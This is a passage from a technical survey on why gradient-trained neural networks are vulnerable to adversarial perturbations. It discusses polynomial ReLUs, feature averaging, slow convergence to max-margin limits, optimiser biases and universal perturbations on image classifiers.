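To get a network that learns separate subclasses, Min and Vidal replace each ReLU with a polynomial ReLU. A neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight v then contributes

v · ReLU(w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹.

For an input of length 1, this is the contribution of an ordinary ReLU neuron multiplied by cosᵖ⁻¹(x, w), where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input x and the weights w. At p = 1 the factor equals 1. At p = 3, an input at 60 degrees to the weights produces a quarter of the ordinary contribution.

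The cosine factor also changes what neurons learn. If training starts from very small weights, it begins with an alignment phase in which neurons rotate but hardly grow. The network's output is still close to zero everywhere, so no training point has a larger loss than another. For training points exactly at the centres, a neuron with a positive outgoing weight turns towards

Σₖ yₖ cosᵖ⁻¹(μₖ, w) μₖ,

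where yₖ is the label of subclass k and the sum covers the centres on which the neuron is active.

Suppose there are two positive centres, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a neuron points along (0.8, 0.6). The value of p determines which way it turns:

- At p = 1 the pull is along (1, 1), so the neuron turns towards the average.
- At p = 2 the pull is along (0.8, 0.6), the neuron's own direction, so it does not turn.
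- At p = 3 the pull is along (0.64, 0.36), so the neuron turns towards the first centre. This makes the pull still more uneven, and the neuron ends up aligned with that centre alone.

If the power were too large, a neuron would respond only to inputs almost parallel to its weights. Its gradient would nearly vanish on all other inputs, and training would stall.

### What the proofs cover

The 2024 paper proves the robustness results for the two explicit classifiers but only partly proves that training produces them. Its theorem on training covers the alignment phase, with one training point exactly at each centre. At p = 1, a positive neuron close to the class average stays close to it. At p ≥ 3, a neuron that starts outside a small region around that average stays outside the region. Min and Vidal conjectured that, with low noise, enough data and neurons, and small random initial weights,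 full training leads to the averaging classifier at p = 1 and to the separate classifier from p = 3 up to some limit.

Their 2025 paper proves convergence to the separate classifier for every p > 2. In the alignment phase, let c be the cosine between a neuron and the centre closest to it. Apart from small errors due to noise, c grows at a rate of at least a constant times

p cᵖ⁻¹(1 − c²),

so it approaches 1. The neurons then grow while staying aligned. If z is the total squared length of the incoming weights of all neurons aligned with one centre, it follows dz/dt = z(1 − z), again up to small errors, and settles near 1. The resulting network withstands attacks of almost √2/2, and the shortfall vanishes as the noise shrinks.

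The theorem requires that, for every subclass, some neuron with the right outgoing sign starts clearly closer to that subclass's centre than to any other centre of the same label. Random weights do not satisfy this in high dimensions, because they are almost equally far from all the centres. In an experiment with ten subclasses in 1,000 dimensions, random initialisation still led to the predicted classifier, although the neurons aligned more slowly.

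The loss is a more important condition for the margin question. Min and Vidal use the squared error, which has a minimum at finite weights, and their guarantee covers a finite period of training, so it doesn't describe a max-margin limit. They note that the alignment analysis carries over to the exponential and logistic losses, but leave the growth phase for those losses open.

### Experiments with the polynomial ReLU

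The synthetic experiments support the conjecture. Min and Vidal trained networks of 2,000 neurons on ten subclasses in 1,000 dimensions, six of them positive, starting from weights with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁷. In the ReLU network (p = 1), the neurons with large weights aligned only with the two class averages. In the polynomial network (p = 3), they covered all ten subclass centres, and the network was much more robust to ℓ2 attacks. With 20 subclasses, the ReLU network became more vulnerable, as the 1/√K formula predicts, while the polynomial network remained robust.

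They also trained networks on MNIST with the Adam optimiser and initial weights of ordinary size. The table shows accuracy on the usual ten-digit task, averaged over five runs.

| Attack and budget | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 | 4.0% | 34.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |
| ℓ2, 1 | 30.1% | 64.0% | 72.6% | 77.5% |
| ℓ1, 10 | 9.8% | 29.4% | 35.4% | 40.2% |

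Robustness improves greatly, with almost no loss of standard accuracy. But this is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism, because this task does not group several digits under one label. The largest gain also comes from moving to p = 2, where the alignment argument predicts no preference for single centres. Much of the improvement may come from suppressing weak responses, which also happens at p = 2.

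In another test, the network classified digits as odd or even, so each digit was a natural subclass. Robustness again rose with p, but the neurons did not learn individual digits. Hidden activity spread over more dimensions at larger p, and Min and Vidal suggest that this explains the gain in robustness.

The theory's assumptions fit better when another network has already grouped the data into clusters. Min and Vidal used a ResNet152 pretrained on ImageNet to extract features from the Caltech256 photographs, and merged the 256 classes arbitrarily into ten. Both accuracy and robustness improved as p grew. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) use similar structure to obtain formal robustness guarantees in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*.

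### Feature averaging and finer labels

In *Feature Averaging*, Li and colleagues prove the ReLU half of the conjecture in a slightly different setting. Their k cluster centres are perpendicular and have length √d, and the noise has standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. They train the incoming weights and biases of a two-layer ReLU network by gradient descent on the logistic loss, starting from small random values. They fix the outgoing weights, half positive and half negative.

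In the proof, each neuron's incoming weights equal their starting value plus a combination of the cluster centres and the noise in individual training points. At each step, the coefficient of a centre changes in proportion to the sum of the loss gradients over the points in its cluster that activate the neuron. If a positive neuron is active on all the positive clusters, the coefficients of their centres grow together. A cluster whose outputs lagged would have larger loss gradients and would catch up, so the outputs on all training points stay balanced. The neuron's weights therefore end up with nearly equal amounts of every positive centre.

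After a finite number of steps, the network classifies nearly all new points correctly, but an attack of order √(d/k) fools it on nearly all of them. Unlike the theorems on KKT points, this result does not require training to approach its limit. The sufficient conditions are severe, since d must grow at least like k¹⁰. However, averaging also appeared after only 100 steps in experiments with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 training points. It still appeared with 50,000 training points.

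Li and colleagues obtained a robust classifier by training on finer labels. Their network learned to identify the cluster of each point, with a separate group of neurons for each cluster's output. They then added up the predicted probabilities of the clusters in each class to recover the two original labels. They prove that with this training each neuron aligns with a single cluster centre, and that the two-label classifier withstands attacks of order √d, the best possible up to a constant. The softmax function, which converts outputs into probabilities, suppresses weak responses much as a negative bias would.

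The finer labels do not force this outcome. Suppose the output for cluster j is

ReLU((μⱼ + Σₗ μₗ)·x),

where the sum covers all clusters in the same class as j, including j itself. At μⱼ, this output is 2d, while the outputs for other clusters in the class are d and those for the opposite class are 0. The network identifies the clusters almost perfectly, yet an attack of order √(d/k) defeats the two-label classifier. Gradient descent avoids this solution in the proven setting, so here its implicit bias makes the network more robust. The bias also fits a preference for small weights. With five clusters per class, the fragile network needs eight times the squared weight norm of the robust one to produce the same gap of d between the correct output and the next largest.

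Li and colleagues tested the same idea on images. They divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and trained new final layers, with 30 hidden neurons, on features from a pretrained ResNet18. When the layers were trained on the two group labels, each neuron's weights correlated about equally with all five class features in its group, but when they were trained on all ten class labels, the weights mostly matched a single class.

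They trained ResNet18 networks from scratch on the two groups of CIFAR-10 classes and on odd and even MNIST digits, using either two or ten labels. To compare the networks fairly, they converted the ten-label networks' outputs into two-label predictions. On both datasets, and on the synthetic data, the networks trained with ten labels kept more of their accuracy as the ℓ2 perturbation budget grew. The extra labels may help a deep network in several ways, so this result doesn't establish that averaging caused the difference. Networks trained on the usual ten CIFAR-10 labels are still highly vulnerable. If averaging explains this too, it must happen among features within each class.

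Adversarial training also separated the features, but less completely. On the synthetic data, the best training budget was 40, about half the distance between two centres. The resulting network was much more robust than one trained normally on two labels, and slightly less robust than one trained on cluster labels.

### What the margin favours in each network

The polynomial ReLU network is homogeneous, because multiplying all its weights by γ multiplies its output by γ². Lyu and Li's margin theorem therefore applies to it with the logistic loss, as it does to a ReLU network. If margin maximisation alone made networks fragile, the polynomial network should be fragile too.

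For ordinary ReLU networks, Frei and colleagues proved that every KKT point on these data is fragile, whatever the initial weights. Li and colleagues found that neat feature averaging depends on small initial weights and a small learning rate, so it covers fewer cases. A ReLU network trained to its limit is thus fragile even if its individual neurons do not contain class averages.

Comparing weight norms shows why the activation matters. A network that must output 1 on each of m perpendicular centres can use a separate neuron for each centre or a single neuron aligned with their average. The cosine between the average and each centre is only 1/√m, so the merged neuron needs larger weights. With a polynomial ReLU of degree p, its squared weight norm is m^(p/2) times that of a neuron serving one centre, whereas the m separate neurons together have m times that norm. Merging therefore lowers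 the total squared norm at p = 1, leaves it unchanged at p = 2, and raises it at p > 2.

Min and Vidal ran a relevant experiment, although they designed it to test the role of the parametrisation. They used 12 positive and 8 negative subclasses in 2,000 dimensions. One of their networks used the cubic activation v · ReLU(w·x)³ without dividing by ‖w‖². It can represent exactly the same functions as the polynomial ReLU network with p = 3, but it needs smaller weights to produce large outputs, because its output grows with the fourth power of the weights. A neuron that merges m centres therefore has only m^(3/4) times the squared norm of a neuron for one centre.

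The table compares the total squared norms of the merged and separate solutions with the outcome of training from small initial weights. The unit is the squared norm of one neuron serving one centre.

| Activation | Two merged neurons | Twenty separate neurons | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6.3 | 20 | Fragile |
| Cubic, divided by ‖w‖² | 64 | 20 | Robust |
| Cubic, not divided | 11 | 20 | Fragile |

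In all three cases, the outcome matches the solution with the smaller weights, and so with the larger parameter-space margin. This suggests that the margin and the learned features are not really competing explanations. The activation determines whether merged or separate features need less weight, and training tends to produce whichever need less. A network with a large parameter-space margin can therefore be fragile or robust, depending on the activation.

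The preference for small weights doesn't require a loss that maximises a margin. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022) proved in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* that, for ReLU networks on perpendicular inputs, gradient flow from small initial weights favours the solution with the smallest variation norm. For a two-layer network, this norm is the sum of |v|‖w‖ over its neurons. The squared error has no max-margin limit, so the same kind of merging can arise without margin maximisation in the strict sense.

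A small norm is only part of the explanation. For the cubic network with division by ‖w‖² and training points at the centres, the merged solution also satisfies the KKT conditions, although its squared norm is about three times that of the separate one. The margin theorem therefore allows both a fragile and a robust limit, and the neurons' early alignment can determine which one training reaches. When Min and Vidal raised the standard deviation of the initial weights from 0.01 to 0.5, keeping the data, activation and margin problem the same, this network also became fragile, though it still reached perfect training accuracy. Training may have approached a worse KKT point, or stopped while the random initial weights still affected the network, as in the results of Melamed and colleagues.

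### An experiment that could separate the two

To tell whether the margin or the learned features are to blame, an experiment would have to change the features while keeping the architecture, data and labels fixed. The experimenter could train two ReLU networks on the logistic loss, one starting from Frei and colleagues' robust solution and the other from small random weights. At regular intervals, the experimenter would record the normalised margin, each neuron's alignment with the cluster centres, and the robust accuracy on new points.

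If the early features determine robustness, the first network should stay robust for as long as anyone would realistically train it. If margin maximisation causes the vulnerability, the network's robust accuracy should fall as its normalised margin grows. Since every KKT point is fragile here, theory predicts that robust accuracy must eventually fall if the loss keeps going to zero, but not how soon. The alignment measurements would show whether any loss of robustness comes from the neurons merging, or from their biases becoming too weak to suppress small responses while the features remain separate.

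The cubic network with division by ‖w‖² would provide the opposite test, because its separate solution has the larger margin. One copy would start with neurons near the class averages and another with neurons near the individual centres, both with equally small weights. Continued margin maximisation could make the first copy more robust if it escapes the merged solution. If it stays merged and fragile at a KKT point, the features it learned early will have mattered more than the larger margin available to it.

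## Whether training comes close enough to the max-margin limit

The margin theorems describe the limit that training approaches as the number of steps goes to infinity. Gradient descent approaches this limit so slowly that a network may still be far from it when training stops. Adam and other popular optimisers may also approach different limits.

### Logarithmic convergence

A small example with an exact solution shows why convergence is slow. Take two points with label +1, (1, 0) and (0, 2), and train a linear classifier on them by gradient flow with the exponential loss, starting from zero weights. Each weight affects only one point, so at time t

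w₁ = ln(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ ln(1 + 4t).

The weights grow so slowly because each point's pull on them shrinks exponentially as its output rises. The hard-margin solution is (1, ½), and for large t the weights are close to

(1, ½) ln t + (0, ln 2).

The second term never vanishes, but it matters less as ln t grows, so the ratio w₂/w₁ exceeds its limit of ½ by about ln 2/ln t.

| Time t | w₂/w₁ | Distance to the nearest point | Share of the best distance |
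|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.649 | 0.839 | 93.8% |
| 10⁴ | 0.575 | 0.867 | 96.9% |
| 10⁸ | 0.538 | 0.881 | 98.5% |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.519 | 0.888 | 99.2% |

Halving the error requires doubling ln t, and so squaring the number of steps, from 10⁴ to 10⁸ for the first halving and to 10¹⁶ for the second. Training for 100 epochs on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, in batches of 128, takes about 39,000 steps. At this rate, halving the remaining error would take 1.5 billion steps, or nearly four million epochs. But the error can be small even when it shrinks slowly. In this example, the classifier has 97% of the best distance by time 10⁴, and only the last few percent would take impractically many steps.

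Deeper networks can approach the limit even more slowly. Lyu and Li proved that in an L-layer ReLU network without biases, the norm of the weights grows only like (ln t)^(1/L), where t is the number of training steps. If training leaves some of the random initial weights of a three-layer network unchanged, their size relative to the rest halves only when ln t grows eightfold, for instance when training continues from 10⁴ to 10³² steps.

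Larger steps increase the normalised margin faster. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a constant step size, and again with steps that grew as the loss fell. After 10,000 epochs the normalised margin was about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ with constant steps and 1.2 × 10⁻³ with growing ones. By then the second run's loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, too small for double-precision arithmetic to represent. The constant-step network therefore had less than a sixth of a margin that the same architecture could reach. The normalised margin is divided by the Lth power of the weight norm, so a moderately excessive norm makes it much smaller, but the constant-step network was still clearly not near the largest margin.

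### Convergence rates in adversarial training

Li and colleagues found that adversarial training can remove the logarithmic delay for linear classifiers under ℓ2 attacks. Let M be the largest distance that any linear classifier can keep from its nearest training point. Under attacks of size ε, each unit of weight in the max-margin direction adds only M − ε to the smallest output, instead of M, so the weights have to grow larger to reach the same loss. They proved that the part of w perpendicular to the max-margin direction stays bounded, so the direction of w gets closer to the max-margin direction as the weights grow.

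With a fixed budget ε, this gains only a constant factor. At ε = 0.95M the weights become roughly 20 times as large, but they still grow like ln t. Doing better requires choosing the number of steps T in advance and setting M − ε to be of order √(ln T/T). The error, measured as 1 minus the cosine of the angle to the limit, is then at most of order ln T/√T. Ignoring the logarithm, halving this bound takes four times as many steps, rather than the square of the original number of steps. But the user must already know M almost exactly, which training is supposed to find. The bound also grows with a power of the number of training points.

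Adversarial training has a simpler advantage that doesn't depend on reaching the limit. Once the classifier labels every attacked training point correctly, it withstands any perturbation within the training budget ε on all of them. At ε = 0.95M, every training point is therefore at least 95% of the best possible distance from the decision boundary.

For attacks in other norms, Li and colleagues proved only a logarithmic rate, and their proof required very small steps. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, removed the restriction on step size for ℓ∞ attacks. They analysed gradient descent on the logistic loss, using the whole training set at every step, and assumed that the data are robustly separable. For any constant step size, the distance between the normalised weights and the robust max-margin direction is at most of order

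ln ln t / ln t.

The earlier result guaranteed only 1/√(ln t). Feng and Paudice also showed that their rate can't be improved in general, using the points (½, ¼) and (½, ½), both with label +1, and a budget of ¼. When both weights are positive, the worst attack moves these points to (¼, 0) and (¼, ¼). The robust max-margin direction is (1, 0), because the second weight has no effect on the first attacked point. But the second attacked point keeps increasing that weight. In the long run w₁ grows like 4 ln t and w₂ like 4 ln ln t, so the error, w₂/w₁, shrinks like ln ln t/ln t. That expression falls by only about a third, from 0.24 to 0.16, when the number of steps rises from 10⁴ to 10⁸.

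The attacked loss can also be slow to fall. For any budget below 2 and any sufficiently large number of steps T, Feng and Paudice construct a robustly separable dataset on which the attacked loss at step T is still above a constant, whatever the step size. The dataset is a single point with one large coordinate and a huge number of coordinates smaller than the budget. The weights of the small coordinates oscillate around zero, and with large steps their combined effect outweighs the progress on the large one. The construction rules out a guarantee that covers all datasets at once, but it needs 16 trillion small coordinates for T = 1,000, so it's no reason to expect the same behaviour on ordinary data.

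### Two neurons and two points

These rates are for linear classifiers. In a network, the weights could grow slowly while the biases quickly moved the boundary to the right place. Smorodinsky and colleagues ruled this out for one very small network:

Φ(x) = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂).

The training points are x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1, so the best boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from each. Only the incoming weights and the biases are trainable. Once both points are classified correctly, gradient flow converges in direction to (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂) = (½, ½, −½, ½). This is the only KKT direction, and its boundary is at 0. Maximising the margin in parameter space therefore leads to the most robust classifier here, unlike in the clustered data of Frei and colleagues.

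Gradient descent has the same limit. During training each neuron specialises, so that the first is active only on the positive point and the second only on the negative one. From then on, a step of size η makes these changes:

- w₁ and b₁ both increase by ½η exp(−w₁ − b₁).
- w₂ decreases, and b₂ increases, by ½η exp(w₂ − b₂).

The boundary is at

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

Because w₁ and b₁ always change by the same amount, w₁ − b₁ stays constant, as does w₂ + b₂. Once training has equalised the two neurons' outputs on their own points, b₂ − b₁ settles at half the sum of these two constants, which is almost never zero. The numerator of x* therefore tends to a constant that depends on where training started, while the denominator grows only like ln t. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that, for step sizes up to 0.5 and almost every initialisation that classifies both points correctly, the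 shortfall from the best distance is bounded above and below by constant multiples of 1/ln t.

Suppose training starts with w₁ = 2.9, w₂ = −0.3 and both biases at zero. Solving the update rules for small steps gives the following path.

| Number of steps × step size | Boundary x* | Distance to the nearest point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 10⁴ | 0.12 | 0.88 |
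| 10⁸ | 0.06 | 0.94 |

Both biases start at zero, which puts the boundary in the best position. Training moves it away within a few dozen units of time and takes extremely long to bring it back. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved a lower bound on x* for starting weights in this range, which standard random initialisation produces with constant probability.

They contrast gradient flow, which reaches robust solutions, with gradient descent, which is too slow. This is a little misleading, because gradient flow has the same logarithmic delay. Their theorem gives only the limit of gradient flow, not how fast it gets there, and the table above, which shows the delay, comes from the continuous-time equations. The delay is caused by the shrinking gradients of the exponential loss, not by taking discrete steps.

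The simulations used 10,000 runs of gradient descent with a step size of 0.05, zero biases and weights drawn from a normal distribution with variance 2. Only 2,368 runs reached a small training loss, because both weights had to start with the right sign. All of these runs reached the balanced state, most of them within a few hundred thousand steps. In about 10% of successful runs, the numerator of x* tends to a value with magnitude at least 1. In these runs, getting within 0.01 of the best distance requires a denominator of about 100, which takes more than 10⁴⁰ steps. Getting within 0.1 requires a denominator of 10, which typically takes around 100,000 steps.

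Whether "prohibitively slow" is fair thus depends on how much robustness one wants. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue, plausibly but without proof, that larger networks are unlikely to be faster, since they may contain parts that behave like this one. They also mention methods that converge much faster for linear classifiers, such as increasing the step size as the loss falls, but warn that too large a step can permanently switch off a neuron in a ReLU network.

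### The limits of Adam, sign descent and Muon

The fragility theorems for ReLU networks concern KKT points of the ℓ2 max-margin problem, which gradient flow converges to in direction. Other forms of steepest descent favour large margins measured in their own norms. *Flavors of Margin* proves that, with infinitely small steps, a smoothed version of the margin in the algorithm's own norm starts to increase as soon as a ReLU network has fitted the data. The theorem gives no guarantee about margins in any other norm.

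Momentum complicates the analysis because each step then depends on past gradients as well as the current one. Gronich and Vardi's proof for Adam and Muon assumes that the weights converge in direction and that the learning rate falls faster than t^(1/L − 1), so that the gradients change little over the steps that momentum averages. For ReLU networks, the proof needs a further condition, which holds if each neuron's pattern of activity on the training points eventually stops changing. This condition appeared to fail in their MNIST experiments.

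The optimisers nonetheless produced different margins within a finite training run, as predicted. Two-layer networks were trained to tell odd from even digits in 2,048 images until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Normalised gradient descent produced the largest ℓ2 margin, Adam and sign descent with momentum produced the largest ℓ∞ margins, and Muon produced the largest margin in its spectral norm. This held for both ReLU and squared ReLU networks.

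As evidence of convergence, Gronich and Vardi report that the weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the final weights throughout the second half of training. But weights whose direction has almost stopped changing can still be far from the limiting direction. If the direction depends on ln t, it will barely move in the second half of any long run, because ln t rises by only 0.7 over that period.

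A rapidly falling learning rate is also not how most people use Adam. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, studied learning rates proportional to t^α and found that the schedule determines the limit:

| Schedule | Limit of Adam without the stability constant | Range of α for three layers |
|---|---|---|
| α < 1/L − 1 | KKT point of the ℓ∞ problem, for smooth networks | below −0.67 |
| 1/L − 1 ≤ α ≤ 1/L − ½ | The same, if the gradient settles in a direction with no zero coordinates | −0.67 to −0.17 |
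| α > 1/L − ½ | KKT point of a weighted ℓ2 problem that depends on the run | above −0.17 |

The last row includes a constant learning rate for any network with more than two layers. With these schedules, new gradients shrink so fast that the early ones never lose their influence on the running average of squared gradients that Adam uses to scale each weight's step. The relative scaling of the weights therefore freezes, and from then on Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a fixed step-size multiplier for each weight. It tends towards a KKT point of

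minimise ½ Σⱼ √ωⱼ θⱼ² subject to yᵢ Φ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i,

where ωⱼ measures the frozen average for weight j. Since the initial weights affect these averages, two runs on the same data can have different limits. For deep linear networks, Gronich and Vardi proved that Adam in this regime doesn't minimise any fixed norm of the weights.

The loss also falls much faster under Adam than under gradient descent. If β is the factor by which the running average decays at each step, the logarithm of the loss eventually falls by about ½ ln(1/β) per step. At the common setting of β = 0.999, the loss drops tenfold about every 4,600 steps. The network's outputs then grow in proportion to the number of steps t instead of ln t, so the slow logarithmic growth that limits gradient descent need not limit Adam. But Adam may only be converging faster to a limit that no theorem about robustness covers.

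Experiments with three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 MNIST images support this account. The ℓ∞ margin was largest with the fastest-decaying learning rate, and small and decreasing with constant or nearly constant rates. Gronich and Vardi repeated the experiment with ordinary initial weights and PyTorch's default stability constant, which should eventually make Adam favour the ordinary ℓ2 margin. Training stopped at a loss of 10⁻¹⁰ or after a million steps. The ℓ2 margin rose late in training for the faster-decaying schedules, but the ℓ∞ margins stayed in the same order to the end. A small network can therefore still show the bias of an earlier phase of training more clearly than that of its eventual limit, even after a million steps.

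### Robustness as training continues

If approaching the limit made networks robust, longer training should help. Lyu and Li's MNIST network became more robust as its margin grew, including on test images. In adversarial training, however, robustness on new data often falls as training continues. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* compares the most robust checkpoint of a 100-epoch run with the last one. The table shows test accuracy for an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255.

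| Optimiser | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last | Standard accuracy, best checkpoint | Standard accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 45.8% | 41.7% | 78.6% | 82.4% |
| AdamW | 39.6% | 38.6% | 65.2% | 69.2% |
| Muon | 43.9% | 43.7% | 78.0% | 85.7% |

Standard accuracy rose in every case while robust accuracy fell, although it hardly fell with Muon. Choosing the best checkpoint by its robustness slightly exaggerates the decline. These runs also used weight decay, which stops the weights from growing without bound, so they provide little evidence about the max-margin limit. They do show that longer training doesn't reliably make a network more robust to new attacks, and that the optimiser affects how much robustness the network loses.

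### Consequences for both sides

Slow convergence weakens the claim that ordinary training will make a classifier robust. The claim still holds approximately for linear classifiers, because they often reach most of the margin early in training. There is no comparable assurance for networks. The two-neuron network loses a fifth of its robustness before it begins to recover, and Lyu and Li's network, trained with a constant step size, had reached only a small part of the attainable margin after 10,000 epochs.

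The gap between real training and the max-margin limit is at least as much of a problem for the opposing claim, that networks are fragile because they approach a fragile limit. Vardi and colleagues and Frei and colleagues proved their results for exact KKT points, and people stop training long before the loss is as small as it was in Vardi and colleagues' experiments. In Lyu and Li's experiment, the network was most fragile early in training, when its margin was smallest, so closeness to the limit can't have been the cause. Random initial weights, which Melamed and colleagues identified as a source of fragility, also matter more the earlier training stops. And a deep network trained by Adam at a constant learning rate may not be approaching an ordinary ℓ2 KKT point.

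Explanations based on early training avoid this difficulty. The merging of clusters in *Feature Averaging*, for example, doesn't require training to approach its limit. If implicit bias makes practical networks fragile, it probably does so through the features they learn early, long before the margin is near its maximum.

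## How well the implicit-bias account fits deep networks

The fragility theorems describe much simpler networks than those used in practice. If the same mechanism makes deep networks fragile, a single perturbation should fool a network on most inputs and transfer to other networks. It should also point along the difference between the class averages, and the network's width should not matter. Experiments on image classifiers support the predictions about most inputs and transfer better than the one about direction, and the prediction about width has hardly been tested outside synthetic data. The measured perturbations are also much smaller than this mechanism can easily explain.

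| Assumption of the fragility theorems | Typical image classifier | How far theory reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Dozens of layers | Margin theorems at any depth, but no fragility theorem |
| Output scales with a fixed power of the weights | Skip connections, biases and normalisation break the rule | Margin theorems for most of these networks |
| Few, nearly uncorrelated clusters | Many kinds of correlated images | A conjecture for more clusters |
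| A linear classifier labels nearly all the data correctly | Linear classifiers do badly on photographs | The same conjecture |
| No wrong labels | Some wrong labels | No fragility theorem |

### Margin theorems beyond homogeneous networks

Vardi's 2022 survey described the implicit bias of non-homogeneous networks, such as ResNets with their skip connections, as not well understood. *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues, 2022) extended the margin theorem to many of these networks. In a quasi-homogeneous network, each weight θⱼ has its own rate λⱼ ≥ 0, and multiplying every θⱼ by c to the power λⱼ multiplies the output by c. A two-layer ReLU network with a bias on its output fits this definition if that bias has rate 1 and all other weights have rate ½. So do ReLU networks with skip connections or with normalisation layers,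 which rescale a layer's activity to a standard size.

Kunin and colleagues proved that gradient flow still approaches a KKT point of a margin problem if the suitably rescaled weights converge and the data cannot be separated without the highest-rate weights. But this problem minimises only the size of the highest-rate weights, which in ResNet-18 are the weights and biases of the last layer.

This lopsided penalty can make even a linear classifier fragile. In their example, the two classes fill balls of radius r around μ and −μ, where μ has length 1. The weights on some coordinates are single parameters, and the weights on the rest are products of several. Gradient flow penalises only the single-parameter weights, so the classifier relies too much on the coordinates whose weights are products. The table applies their formula when the part of μ in those coordinates has length 0.5.

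| Radius of each ball | Distance to the boundary, all weights penalised | Distance to the boundary, only some penalised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

As the balls shrink, they become easier to separate and the best possible distance grows, but the lopsided classifier's distance falls towards zero as the radius approaches 0.5. Kunin and colleagues saw the same collapse when they trained such a classifier in three dimensions. This is a second way that margin maximisation can cause fragility, and it doesn't require ReLUs or clusters.

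For deep networks with normalisation, however, the extended theorem removes a step that the fragility proofs depend on. Those proofs write each neuron's incoming weights as a combination of training inputs, which works because the margin problem penalises every weight. For a weight θⱼ without a penalty, the KKT conditions require only

Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∂Φ(θ; xᵢ)/∂θⱼ = 0,

where the λᵢ are again the multipliers of the training points. This equation does not express θⱼ in terms of the data. In a ResNet-18 it is all the conditions say about any layer before the last, so they put no direct limit on how steeply those layers respond to the input. The theorem therefore predicts neither robustness nor fragility for such a network.

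*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) requires only that a network's departures from exact scaling grow more slowly than its output. This condition covers skip connections and smooth activations such as GELU, as well as architectures such as VGG and, without batch normalisation, ResNet and DenseNet. Once the training loss is low enough relative to these departures, the normalised margin rises almost steadily and the weights converge in direction. Under somewhat stronger conditions, the result also holds for ordinary gradient descent with any fixed step size.

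The limit is a KKT point for a simplified network, defined as the limit of Φ(sθ; x)/sᴸ as s grows, where L is the power of s with which the output scales when the weights are large. The KKT result requires the gradient of the output with respect to the weights to be continuous in both the original and simplified networks. It therefore does not apply to ReLU networks, or to GELU networks, whose simplified versions are ReLU networks. Cai and colleagues' definition does not cover normalisation layers or softmax attention, which most transformers use.

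Deeper networks also approach the limit more slowly. A ResNet-18 without batch normalisation has L = 18, so halving the bound on the gap between the true margin and the smoothed margin used in the proof requires ln t to grow by a factor of 262,144.

Weight decay offers a more practical link to these theorems. If training includes a penalty (κ/2)‖θ‖² and settles at a point where the total gradient is zero, then

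κθ = Σᵢ gᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ),

where gᵢ > 0 measures how steeply the loss at point i still falls as its output rises. The weights are again a combination of the training gradients, as at a KKT point, and training doesn't need to run forever. *ImpMIA* (2025) uses relations of this kind to infer which examples a network was trained on, and reports that they hold in practice for architectures the theorems do not cover. That supports the general form of the equation. It is weaker support for the fragility proofs, which also need the other KKT conditions, including that only points exactly on the margin contribute.

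### Image data and the cluster assumption

The condition on the clusters is harder to meet than the one on the architecture. Colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, as in CIFAR-10, have d = 3,072 dimensions. With perpendicular centres and no noise, the theorem of Frei and colleagues allows up to 307 clusters. It allows nine if the centres have a pairwise correlation of 0.01, and none if the correlation is 0.1.

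Pixel values are never negative, so unprocessed photographs all correlate positively with one another, often strongly. Subtracting the average image removes much of this correlation, but hardly enough to bring it below 0.01 for every pair of image types. The theorem's assumptions also imply that a linear classifier can label nearly all the data correctly. This is roughly true for telling two handwritten digits apart, but not for CIFAR-10, where linear classifiers label fewer than half of the images correctly.

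Wrong labels cause a separate difficulty because a KKT network fits every training label, including the wrong ones, which makes its behaviour on new data hard to predict. Frei and colleagues note that all known useful guarantees for nonlinear networks that fit noisy labels require fewer training points than dimensions. These guarantees don't cover CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, or about 16 per dimension.

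The theorems therefore don't apply directly to photographs. The mechanism could still operate outside the conditions assumed in the proofs, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### One perturbation for most images

Most of the detailed measurements are old. *Universal adversarial perturbations*, from 2016, tested six ImageNet classifiers. For each network, the researchers computed a single perturbation from 10,000 training images, then added it to 50,000 other photographs. Each perturbation had an ℓ2 length of 2,000, or 4% of the average image's length, and changed its network's answer on 82% to 90% of the photographs. A random perturbation of the same length changed about 10% of the answers in the one network where they tried it.

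Very few images are enough to find such a direction. In the same study, a perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled one of the networks on more than 30% of new photographs. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) reports that perturbations computed from 64 images had fooling rates above 40% on every network tested.

The implicit-bias account predicts such shared directions, while explanations based on each network's random initial weights do not obviously predict them. The perturbation in the theorems has to change sign with the label and the measured ones do not, but this difference may only reflect the number of classes. A fixed vector can push only one of two classes across the boundary, but when there are a thousand classes, a vector that adds evidence for one class can change the prediction on images of all the others. This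 matches the measurements, in which the perturbations moved most images into a few dominant classes.

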